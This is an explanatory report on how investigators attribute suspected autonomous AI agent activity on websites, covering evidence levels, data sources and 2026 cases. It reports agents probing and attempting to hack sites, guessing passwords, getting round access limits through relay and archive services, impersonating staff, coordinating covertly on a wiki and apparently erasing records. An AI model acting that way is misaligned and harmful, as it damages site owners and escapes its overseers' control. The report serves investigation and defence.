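# Attributing suspected autonomous AI agent activity on external systems

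## What does it mean to attribute activity to an AI agent?

In computer security, attribution is a reasoned claim about what or who produced an activity. For decades the suspects were people, such as criminals, spies or disgruntled employees, but in 2026 they also came to include AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as web requests. That year, website owners, outside researchers and journalists repeatedly found traces on public websites that they attributed to agents. A trace is any surviving record of activity, such as a log line, a page edit or an archived request. The best-documented findings pointed to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and several became public before OpenAI had said anything about them.

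On 20 October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics test for AI models, noticed that something was probing its website. Its staff planted a decoy endpoint (an address where a site takes requests from programs) and opened a channel for the visitors to write to them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news article, in three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the channel received 487 messages, some from senders posing as Epoch employees.

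Epoch could count the requests to its site and read the messages, but it did not learn from them who was responsible. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had been testing about 40 agents that day. Its staff found the episode when they reread the agents' transcripts, and they told Epoch the next morning. They also identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch says it did not verify this independently, so it is relying on Trajectory Labs' word.

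### What a website owner can see

Machines on the internet send and receive data using IP addresses, which are numbers such as 203.0.113.7. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, but they often don't identify who is using an address, because much software runs on computers rented from cloud providers. For example, a program on a machine rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, reaches the web from a Microsoft address, so the registry lists Microsoft rather than the customer running the program.

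A web server normally writes one line to its log for every request, recording the time, the sender's address, the page requested and whether the server delivered it. The line usually includes a user-agent string, a short text in which the requesting program describes itself, for example as a version of the Chrome browser or a search engine's crawler. (The term is unrelated to AI agents.) The program's author can put any text there. An address is harder to fake because the reply has to reach the sender, but a sender can use a relay service, a public service that fetches or opens a page for its user, so that the target's log contains only the service's address.

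Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages. A copy can show that a page contained certain text on a given day, even if the owner has since deleted it, but not who wrote the text. A missing copy is weak evidence that the text was never there, because archives rarely visit obscure sites.

### The claims inside the word

"OpenAI's agents did this" sounds like one claim. It bundles together several, and each needs evidence of its own:

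1. Automation: a program sent the requests, not a person at a keyboard.
2. Agent: the program was a language-model agent, which chose its next step in the light of the last reply, and not a script following fixed rules.
3. Autonomy: no person chose the actions one by one, even if a person set the task.
4. Common source: several traces come from the same source and so form a cluster, whether or not anyone can name the source.
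5. Operator: a named party was running the agent at the time. This may be the company that made the model, a customer or an outside tester.
6. Developer: a named company made the model.
7. Model or test: a particular model, training run or evaluation produced the activity.
8. Intent: the behaviour was, or was not, what the operator or developer wanted.

The levels in this list are only roughly ordered. Someone with only the site's own records can usually establish the lower levels, while the higher ones mostly require records from inside a company. An investigator can still skip levels, for instance by recognising the developer's model without knowing who was running it.

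Evidence can strongly support one claim about an agent's activity and only weakly support another, as edits to a German-language wiki show. collusion.wiki, a public report and data set, examined about 17,000 edits from May and June 2026 and found that 98.5% came from Azure addresses. People had edited the wiki about 20 times in the previous decade. Thousands of edits from a data centre are hard to explain without automation, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI was the operator, because many other companies also use Azure. The report concedes that, based on the addresses, the operator could be either OpenAI or an outside customer running OpenAI's models on rented Azure machines. The agents' self-chosen names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", are some evidence of who developed the models, though anyone can type a name. The report's argument that OpenAI was the operator therefore relies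 on other evidence, including visits to the wiki from addresses registered to the company. It leaves open whether the task was part of training or an evaluation.

Attributing activity to a particular test can also suggest a different company from the one that developed the model. On 17 June 2026 something sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently in search of figures on school counsellors and race-related bullying. The nonprofit research group Transluce believes that the question behind the requests came from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Google published. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* describes hints of ChatGPT in the activity, but also describes the attribution as unconfirmed. Both could be true, because any company can run its models on a rival's published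 questions. A reader who assumed that the benchmark's publisher ran the agent could therefore name the wrong firm.

Investigators can sometimes be sure that an agent was active without being able to identify its model or operator. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had been inside its systems, but it did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it. OpenAI identified both five days later, according to the forensic-software firm Elcomsoft. Many smaller finds are never traced to a model and operator. By September a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but could not connect most of the new ones to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

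Intent is the hardest claim to establish, because it must specify who intended what. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the outside tester Irregular, describes one of the company's own evaluations, in which a model was to help a malicious employee access a company's database. The engineers made up a name for the target company and later discovered that it matched a real domain. An agent that attacks that domain is following its instructions, but nobody chose the domain's real owner as a target. Trajectory Labs' agents were not told to break into websites or impersonate staff, but they were given an impossible goal and told repeatedly never to give up. Whether their break-in attempts count as intended depends on how much responsibility the prompt's writer bears for foreseeable results.

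### How far a piece of evidence moves a claim

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the gap between these claims. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose a wiki receives an edit from an Azure address, and that 90% of the edits programs make there come from Azure, compared with 1% of those people make (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for the claim that a program made this edit is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. If the wiki's owner began with odds of 1 to 9 that a program made it (a 10% chance), multiplying by 90 gives odds of 10 to 1 (about a 91% chance). The same address doesn't help the owner tell whether the operator was OpenAI or one of its customers if either would use Azure 90% of the time, because the ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.90 =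 1 and the odds don't change.

Attribution also depends on how likely an agent's involvement was to begin with, which public discussion tends to leave out. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. Large systems often break down for ordinary reasons, so an outage alone is very weak evidence that an agent was involved. The speculation about superintelligence also skipped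 the question of whether there had been an attack at all.

### What the study of cyberattacks offers

Analysts of computer intrusions worked through much of this before AI agents existed. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) treated attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that an attribution problem is either solved or unsolvable. They divided the work into levels: tactical analysis of how an intrusion worked, operational analysis of the attack's overall design and the sort of attacker it suggests, and strategic analysis of who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because forensic records can show how an intruder got in but seldom show a motive.

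A wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture, helps at the upper levels. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government and university networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital evidence, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspected buildings. They could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding this material.

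*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a way to keep records during an investigation. It describes each event by four features: an *adversary* uses a *capability* (a tool or technique) over some *infrastructure* (addresses, domains, accounts) against a *victim*. Each feature has its own confidence value, so an analyst can be sure of the victim and the address while the adversary field is still empty, as it usually is at first. The four features form the corners of a diamond, and the analyst moves along its edges from the known to the unknown, which is called pivoting. For example, an address in one victim's log may lead to other victims that the same address contacted.

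Several of the model's distinctions apply to agents with little change. Caltagirone and his co-authors distinguish the adversary's operator, who does the hacking, from its "customer", who stands to benefit and may be someone else. They also distinguish infrastructure the adversary owns from infrastructure an intermediary controls, knowingly or not, and victims typically mistake the intermediary for the adversary. When an agent's traffic arrives through a relay service, a website owner is likely to make the same mistake.

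Perhaps their most useful advice is that analysts have to choose the features they use to group events to suit the question, because features that sort intrusions by attacker may not sort them by the author of the malware. With agents, analysts could similarly confuse the operator with the developer. A shared project label may link traces to one operator's job, whereas a shared turn of phrase may show only that many operators used the same model. They also warn that unrelated activities can overlap because both use shared hosting or a publicly available tool. Once an analyst adds an unrelated event to a cluster, its features lead the analyst to add others, which compounds the error.

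Rid and Buchanan thought the Diamond Model's formal notation might imply more precision than the evidence has. Likelihood ratios can have the same problem, because in real cases nobody knows the two probabilities well. The ratio is useful mainly because it requires the investigator to state what else could have produced the trace.

### What changes when the suspect is software

Much of the older method relies on hackers being people with working hours. A US indictment of five Chinese military officers described control servers whose activity matched the business day in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warned that such patterns are easy to fake. Agents pose a more basic problem, because an agent works whenever someone has started its job. Its timing can reveal the schedule of a run, and perhaps when somebody intervened, but not a time zone. Even the dates that agents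 write down can mislead. On the German wiki, many agents put dates in their names, apparently because each had received a different, randomly assigned date as "today".

People also have a native language. When the security company Kaspersky examined spyware called Careto, it found Spanish slang that it thought very uncommon in a non-native speaker. But a language model can write idiomatic Spanish for an operator anywhere. The language of an agent's traces may reflect the task or the website, and an investigator can infer almost nothing from it about the operator's nationality.

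Investigators can sometimes identify a human attacker through habits built up over years. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike followed the handle "cpyy" from a series of breaches to a named man, then to his photo album, and from details in the photographs to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. The agents on the German wiki used more than 3,700 names in about six weeks, and none of those names belonged to a person whose life could be traced. The model does persist from one agent to the next, but a developer may rent the same model to thousands of customers, so its characteristic behavior is better evidence of who made it than of who was running it.

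Agents leave evidence that human intruders rarely do. Their requests often reveal their task, down to the exact statistic they were looking for. The operator or developer may also hold a transcript of every step, including the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Trajectory Labs used such transcripts to learn what its agents had done to Epoch, and the researchers behind collusion.wiki expected OpenAI's transcripts to contain much more evidence of the agents' motives than the wiki did. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states could see enough to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. With agents, the developer can see the most, but it usually also has the most to lose from the finding.

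### The main cases of 2026

The cases below appear in the order the activity began, except where only the date of a report is clear. In most cases, the public learned of the activity weeks or months later.

- 6 March to 16 September: agents apparently use the web-scanning service urlquery.net to get round access limits, with weaker traces from November 2025; Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, publish the evidence on 23 September, the day Australia's prime minister announces that OpenAI agents infiltrated government websites.
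- March to 20 September: OpenAI agents take mostly public data from 55 websites, according to the forensics company Asymmetric Security, whose findings Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports on 1 October.
- From April: Anthropic's Claude models enter the systems of three organisations during tests; the company discloses this on 30 July, as IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts.
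- May: Google's Gemini enters three outside organisations' systems with guessed credentials; Google confirms it on 18 September, in Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026).
- 5 May to 18 June: agents attack RubyGems, a distribution service for software packages, on the dates that Cable and colleagues give.
- 24 May to 22 June: agents trade answers on the German wiki; OpenAI later acknowledges the activity.
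- 28 May to 17 June: agents probe Library and Archives Canada and the US Department of Education.
- 9 to 13 July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face; METR (2026), an outside evaluator, investigates the period from 26 June to 13 July.
- 4 August: Britain's AI Security Institute discloses, in AISI's *Incident Report*, that agents in its own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.
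- 9 September: researchers report OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites, in Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*.
- 20 October: Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's website.

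## How are reports and traces of suspected agent activity collected?

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 cases comes from records kept for other purposes. A wiki saves old versions of its pages so that editors can undo mistakes, and a link-scanning service keeps its results so that security staff can look up a suspicious page. Both leave out information that an investigator would want. How long a record lasts depends on the site, so the retention times in the table are only typical.

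| Source | What it records | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki edit history | The text of each saved edit, its time, and the editor's name or address | Usually anyone | Often as long as the wiki, unless the owner purges it | Visits without an edit; on some wikis, very short edits |
| Public URL scans | The web address someone submitted, the time, and what the page returned | Anyone, unless the submitter made the scan private | From months to many years | Private scans; usually the submitter's identity |
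| Web archives | The exact address requested, the time, and a copy of the response | Anyone | Indefinitely, in principle | Who asked for the copy; pages that nobody saved |
| Package registries | Uploaded software, version numbers, times, account names | Anyone, though only the registry sees its own logs | Until the registry or the uploader withdraws the package | The uploader's address; what happened after a download |
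| Site owners' logs | Every request that reached the server | The owner and sometimes the hosting company | Often weeks or months | The true origin of requests that came through a relay |
| Tips and intake forms | Whatever the sender chooses to report | The recipient | As long as the recipient keeps it | Anything that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Incident registries | Summaries of reports that are already public | Anyone | Indefinitely, in principle | Events that nobody has published |

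### The German wiki investigation

Most of the later searches started from the German wiki described in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published at collusion.wiki on 4 September. After the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. They had no suspicious site to start from and tried several ways of looking. One was to ask an AI model, Kimi K3, what kind of website an agent could still post to if its developer had meant it only to read the web. Its answer included early wikis. A follow-up question produced the name of the software family that the German wiki uses, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), which quotes the report's appendix. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that the researchers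 chose Kimi to avoid setting off safety filters.

By September much of the evidence was hidden because a volunteer moderator had been deleting it. The moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and spent weeks removing it, at around 100 pages a day by TNW's account, while the agents were creating about 400. But deleting a wiki page usually hides it and keeps its edit history. Each saved edit records the page's text at that point, so the last edit before the deletion gives the final content and the earlier ones show how the page grew. Von Arx and colleagues used this history to rebuild the deleted pages, which they host on a copy of the wiki.

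The rebuilt pages have gaps because the sites don't save short edits. The German wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and Fractal, another site the agents used, saves only those of more than 100. As a result, Von Arx and colleagues could not recover a few deleted pages. Such limits also make the start of an episode the part most likely to be lost. TNW describes the agents' first edits on other public wikis, from 11 May, as mostly the word "test", which is too short for either site to save.

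The researchers gathered about 18,000 posts, counting each edit separately, so an agent that corrected its own page three times added three to the total. Roughly 17,000 of the edits were on the German wiki, and about 13,000 of those came in the week beginning 16 June. Counting pages or distinct messages instead would give a smaller total, so two totals are comparable only if they use the same unit and cover the same sites.

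Most wikis show who edited a page but not who read it. The German wiki's host also publishes visitors' IP addresses, so Von Arx and colleagues could examine visits as well as edits. In June alone, they counted 380,901 requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool. Without the visitor records, they would have had the agents' messages but very little evidence of who was reading them.

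The researchers released the posts as a download and in an online explorer, sorted by day, page and agent name. Willison turned the files into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can query in a browser. Before release, the researchers tried to remove all personal information, and they left out human edits except for the moderators' deletions. This protects the wiki's users, but apart from those deletions, the download contains only edits that the researchers had already judged to be the agents' work. Checking how often they mistook a person for an agent therefore requires the wiki's own logs, most of which are still public. There were few human edits to misjudge because people had almost stopped editing the German wiki, but the same omission would matter much more for a busy wiki.

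Copies of the report also differ in their wording. One lists visits from "OpenAI-related IP addresses", while another lists visits from OpenAI employees' addresses. Attributing the visits to employees is a stronger claim, so anyone who quotes the report should keep the copy they used.

### From one find to the next

Within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. He had given the released data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same traces, such as the odd names the agents had chosen and the phrases they reused. He told Axios that he had wondered how to find other sites like the German wiki.

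Searches of this kind are pivots, and they follow a simple loop:

1. Take an indicator from a known trace, preferably a rare one. An agent on the German wiki created a page called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", which nobody is likely to type by chance. "Test link", a phrase from the agents' earliest edits, would match a great many innocent pages.
2. Search for it wherever it might recur, for example in search engines, web archives and the lists of recent changes on similar wikis.
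3. Read each match in context and discard those with another explanation. After 4 September these included news stories and copies of the data set, which contain the same names.
4. Collect new indicators from the matches that survive, such as links to other sites, and start again.

Each round of searching moves further from the original trace. A page found in the third round may be connected to the German wiki only by a phrase it shares with a page from the second. Now that the agents' names have been published, anyone can also imitate them. Edit dates help rule out imitation, because a post that a wiki saved in June cannot be copying a report that appeared in September.

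Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat platform Discord. Most of the group's finds are only a handful of posts each, and Axios notes that much of the material has no independent confirmation. One of the larger finds is on a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July and left each other links, according to Fortune (2026). Other researchers found more than 100 messages that agents had posted on simple text-sharing sites while working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. According to Reuters, investigators also found traces on the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and on an old hobbyist site about text-editing software.

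Small finds are harder to assess than the German wiki. Thirty edits contain few names and phrases to compare, and one person could write them in an afternoon, so linking them to the larger case depends on how distinctive the shared features are. Von Arx and colleagues still thought several of the new sites were convincing enough to include. Within a week, they had added ten previously undisclosed websites to their report. At that time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

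### Records kept by scanners and archives

When an agent reaches its target through a relay service, the service may keep its own record. One such service is urlquery.net, a free tool that opens a link in a browser and records what happens. Cable and colleagues, most of them at the research group Transluce or partner organisations, collected about 30,000 of its scans from November 2025 to September 2026 and published them for download. The addresses in the scans often show what the agent was looking for. One series from 6 March records, in order, an agent's attempts to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics.

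The paper calls these scans "potentially from agents" and grades the evidence as higher or moderate confidence. It compares targets, tactics and timing to link some of the activity to the swarm on the German wiki. All three are reasonable grounds for linking traces, but an investigator who used only one of them to select scans for a data set would include unrelated traffic.

A rule that includes every scan of a certain public data site will also include students and journalists who wanted the same figures. A rule based on technique would exclude most of them, but it might include security staff, who are among the main users of a scanning service and submit strange or hostile-looking addresses as part of their job. Choosing a busy week and keeping whatever looks automated is no safer, because automated systems are among the regular submitters on a comparable service, urlscan.io, according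 to its documentation, *Website Scans*. The traces from November 2025 illustrate the problem. They are fairly crude attempts to find theme-park and Thai government statistics, and the main reason to connect them with the later activity is that both went to the same sources. Cable and colleagues say they are less confident that the same agents were involved.

Other companies' agents are even harder to filter out, because they may use the same services for similar tasks. On 14 October a volunteer described a series of searches, made through urlquery, for historical newspapers in five archives. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, where the post appeared, lists the model and operator as unknown. The 30,000 scans may therefore include some unrelated to OpenAI.

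They also leave out private scans, which users can make with a urlquery account. Agents tried to register an account on 14 June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). If they or others succeeded, some of the activity may have been hidden from the public. The total could therefore overcount one company's scans and still undercount the scans made by all agents.

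Scans from November 2025 were still available ten months later, and urlscan.io has kept its scans since December 2016 without removing old ones. So an investigator who thinks of a new indicator can search years of past activity, which is rarely possible with a server log.

Web archives can also hold records of agents' requests. The Portuguese archive Arquivo.pt lets users save a page on request. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had used this feature to send requests to other sites and retrieve data. Because the agents triggered these saves themselves, the archive recorded the full address of each request and its time to the second.

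The archive holds 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education website and 899 to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian requests came on 28 May and 9 June and concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them contained attack attempts. In the education department requests, the researchers could follow the 40 seconds before a failed hacking attempt request by request, as something entered one unusual value after another in the same field. Without the agents' reasoning, they could not tell what those entries were for. The archive preserved the Canadian requests just as well, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

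Investigators can work quickly because so much material is public. The forensics company Asymmetric Security used only public data and took 48 hours to produce its list of 55 websites, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). The company also claims that the agents erased some records or made them inaccessible. If so, the surviving traces are a biased sample that may leave out the activity that would look worst. Two days is also little time to rule out other explanations for traffic to 55 sites.

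### What owners, registries and insiders can add

A site owner's log is the fullest record of what reached a website, but outside investigators rarely see one. Reuters contacted the owners of several obscure sites on the volunteers' list, and none replied. Vanderbilt University did not respond either, and the University of Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Some owners may have already deleted the relevant logs. A server that keeps logs for 60 days would have had none from May or June when the story broke in September.

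Owners may also not have noticed the activity. After Cable and colleagues told the US Department of Education about the 200,000 requests, a spokesperson said the department had seen no impact on its services. A large website can handle that much traffic, so its staff may have no reason to read the log unless someone outside asks them to.

Vanderbilt had unintentionally made some of its records public, including a statistics page that showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read, Fortune reports. The queries are unusually direct evidence of what the agents were trying to find. The key may belong to someone who had no part in the activity, so a careful researcher would have to remove it before publishing the log.

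Package registries such as RubyGems preserve uploaded software, so an investigator can read the code and see when it was uploaded and under what account name. The registry's operator also knows the address it came from, but doesn't normally publish it. When a package is malicious, the operator has good reason to withdraw it quickly, and outsiders then depend on copies, which mirrors and security companies sometimes have. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, volunteers reported finding some of the agents' code in a public data set that had copied it automatically.

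Tips provide material that no search of the public web would find. Transluce put a "Get Involved" form beside its urlquery data and now publishes volunteers' investigations alongside its staff's. People inside companies can tell journalists about internal events. In a report quoted by Willison, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published, but denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A tip like this can show that internal records exist and where to ask for them. Until those records are released, readers have to rely on the journalists' judgement of their sources.

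### What gets into an incident registry

Incident registries collect cases that are already public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards whose entries include AI-generated summaries and a short explanation of why each event qualifies. According to its entry, the German wiki incident qualifies because AI systems were involved and their use led directly to harm, in the form of property damage and the disruption of an online community. The rule concerns harm, and the entry's attribution of the incident to OpenAI's agents comes from the news coverage.

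The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the wiki, and their details conflict. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, since the edits were made from May to July 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki activity and the attack on Hugging Face into a single incident, although Von Arx and colleagues think two separate swarms were responsible. All three entries summarize the same reporting on the wiki incident, so a reader could mistake them for three incidents or three independent confirmations.

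Transluce uses a different rule and collects "notable instances of AI agent activity on the public internet". An entry need not describe any harm or name a company. One volunteer post from October reports that models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during public benchmark runs, though no attempt was confirmed to have succeeded. An event like that might not qualify as an incident under a test of actual harm. The two collections would therefore produce different estimates of how often agents misbehave, even if both had complete and accurate information.

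### What a search for known agents misses

A pivot looks for traces that resemble earlier ones, so it mostly finds more activity from the same source. The effect can be large. If two developers' agents, A and B, have left *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> traces, and a search catches a share *c*<sub>A</sub> of the first and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the second, then

A's share of the finds = *c*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub> ÷ (*c*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>)

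In an invented example, agents A and B have each left 1,000 traces. A search for names typical of A catches 60% of A's traces and 2% of B's, so it returns 600 from A and 20 from B. A then seems to be responsible for 97% of the activity, when the true figure is half.

The searches of September 2026 had this bias at several points. Von Arx and colleagues looked at kinds of software where a restricted agent might be able to post, so they would have missed agents that communicated some other way. The German wiki had been almost dormant, so thousands of new edits stood out, but the same agents could have made 30 edits to a busy wiki without attracting attention. The volunteers then searched for names and phrases from that one site. Many of the names included "OpenAI", and agents without distinctive names would have been much harder to find.

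Large searches also produce coincidences. A phrase that turns up by chance on one page in ten million will appear on about 100 pages in a billion. If an investigator finds a page by searching for a phrase, the phrase is weaker evidence than it would be on a page found another way. It helps to look for a second feature that wasn't used in the search, such as the page's date or the subject of the agents' task.

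A better way to compare developers would be to choose the sites in advance, for example by taking a random set of dormant wikis and examining every edit from a given month. Most of that work would turn up nothing, which may be why volunteers prefer to follow leads. But the results do change when people look elsewhere. Of the three volunteer posts that Transluce published in October, one identified models from three other developers, and in the other two the volunteers could not name a model. The intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models became public because Anthropic disclosed them, and a search of old wikis for names like "OpenAIResearcher" would not have found them.

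## How do investigators tell an autonomous agent from a person or an ordinary bot?

Suppose a website's log contains several hundred requests for the same obscure statistic. Before investigators can ask whose agent sent them, they have to decide whether an agent sent them at all. At least five explanations compete:

- A scripted scraper: a program that collects data by following rules its author fixed in advance.
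- A criminal group: people after money, passwords or access, who may work by hand, with scripts or with AI.
- A person using an AI tool: someone who instructs a model step by step and decides what to do with each result.
- A person posing as an agent: someone who writes what an agent might write, as a joke, for attention or to mislead.
- An agent acting alone: a model that received a task and chose its own steps.

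The five explanations overlap, since a criminal group can run agents, and an agent can write a script and leave it running. They differ in who or what chose each step, and why. Outsiders have to infer both from behaviour, and each of the usual signs rules out only some of the explanations.

| Sign | Explanations it counts against | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed approach after a failure | A simple scraper | A scraper with built-in fallbacks; a person, with or without AI; an agent |
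| Requests that follow a research question | A general-purpose crawler; most criminal groups | A scraper written for that data; a student or journalist, with or without AI; an agent |
| Messages addressed to other agents | A scraper; most criminal groups | A person posing as an agent; a person directing several agents; an agent |
| High volume | A person working by hand | A scraper; a criminal group with scripts; an agent |
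| Regular rhythm | A person acting whenever they feel like it | Any program on a schedule, including a scraper or an agent |

A person using an AI tool is the hardest alternative to rule out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of agents change their approach after a refusal, compared with 50% of people using AI tools and 5% of scrapers. An agent is then 12 times as likely as a scraper to change its approach, but only 1.2 times as likely as a person using an AI tool.

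The volume of activity helps distinguish an autonomous agent from a person directing a tool, because someone who reads every result before deciding on the next step can manage dozens of steps in an hour but not thousands. However, that person can also tell the tool to continue unsupervised. From then on its actions count as autonomous, even if the person checks on it later.

### The search for Thai drug statistics

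The best-known example of adaptation in the public scans dates from 6 March 2026, when something used the link-scanning service urlquery.net to look for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. According to Cable and colleagues, it first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried a service that converts web pages into text, and when that failed too, it sent a custom program.

A simple scraper would have repeated the first request or stopped. A better one might have reached the second step, because programmers often give scrapers an alternative route for pages that don't load. The third step is harder to explain this way, since the scraper's author would have needed to prepare a program for a problem that hadn't yet come up. Investigators can test this by comparing attempts on different websites. A scraper with built-in fallbacks should try them in the same order everywhere, while an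 agent's next step should depend on the error it has just received.

None of this rules out a person, since someone with programming experience could have taken all three steps in an afternoon, more easily with an AI tool. Later activity is stronger evidence against a person. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique and targeted many of the same sources as the agents on the German wiki. It is very unlikely that anyone chose those requests individually. But this applies to the March sequence only if the same actor was behind both, and much of the evidence for that is the shared technique.

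Cable and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents learned the behaviour over one or more training runs. The November 2025 scans look like simple lookups, by March something was finding ways round access limits, and in May and June there were attempts to break in. They say the evidence is consistent with learning but does not prove it. Harder tasks could produce the same progression. If agents did learn the technique, its use becomes weaker evidence of adaptation over time, because an agent that already knows it can use it at once, without failed attempts, and will look more like a script.

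The order of events and the number of hacking attempts help investigators tell agents from criminals and automated scanners. Cable and colleagues found attempts to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case, there were only a few attempts, and they came after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed. A criminal would have little reason to try ordinary ways of getting health statistics first, and an automated vulnerability scanner would normally send far more probes. However, Cable and colleagues directly link only the Australian and Data USA attempts to the swarm that OpenAI had acknowledged.

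### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested regular rhythm as a signal on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. Within days of its opening, agents there appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Li tried to find out how much of this people had prompted. As good reasons to suspect human involvement, Li cites findings from the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post as any agent.

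Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule. On Moltbook, an agent would wake every four hours or more, read the forum and decide whether to post. If nobody interfered, its posts should have been fairly evenly spaced, whereas a person telling it to post immediately would disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts ÷ mean of those intervals

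An account that always posts exactly four hours after its last post has a CoV of 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Li excluded comments because an agent could reply whenever someone mentioned it. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts that Li required. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

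Li then looked for the earliest posts on six themes that had attracted attention. None came from an account in the autonomous group. Three themes (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with accounts in the human-influenced group. The first anti-human post came from an account in the ambiguous group, with a CoV of 0.881, but Li attributes this theme to people as well, because its share of posts fell about sevenfold after a site shutdown.

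The shutdown is also the main check on the method. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to affect two groups differently. Accounts that people were using should have come back first, because those people would have noticed the problem and logged in again. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

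This support is weaker than it appears. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% of accounts that the paper classes as human-influenced. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents, which needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so both may be accurate, but the explanations contradict each other.

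Li used the shutdown to confirm the irregularity, but the shutdown may have created some of it. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would normally have a CoV of 0. If it had ten such intervals before the shutdown and ten after, a single 68-hour gap between them would raise its CoV to nearly 2, and the method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes leaving out intervals shorter than one second but does not mention leaving out the shutdown. Any account that posted before the breach and returned soon after the shutdown would have a similar gap, so it would tend to look irregular whether or not anyone was prompting it.

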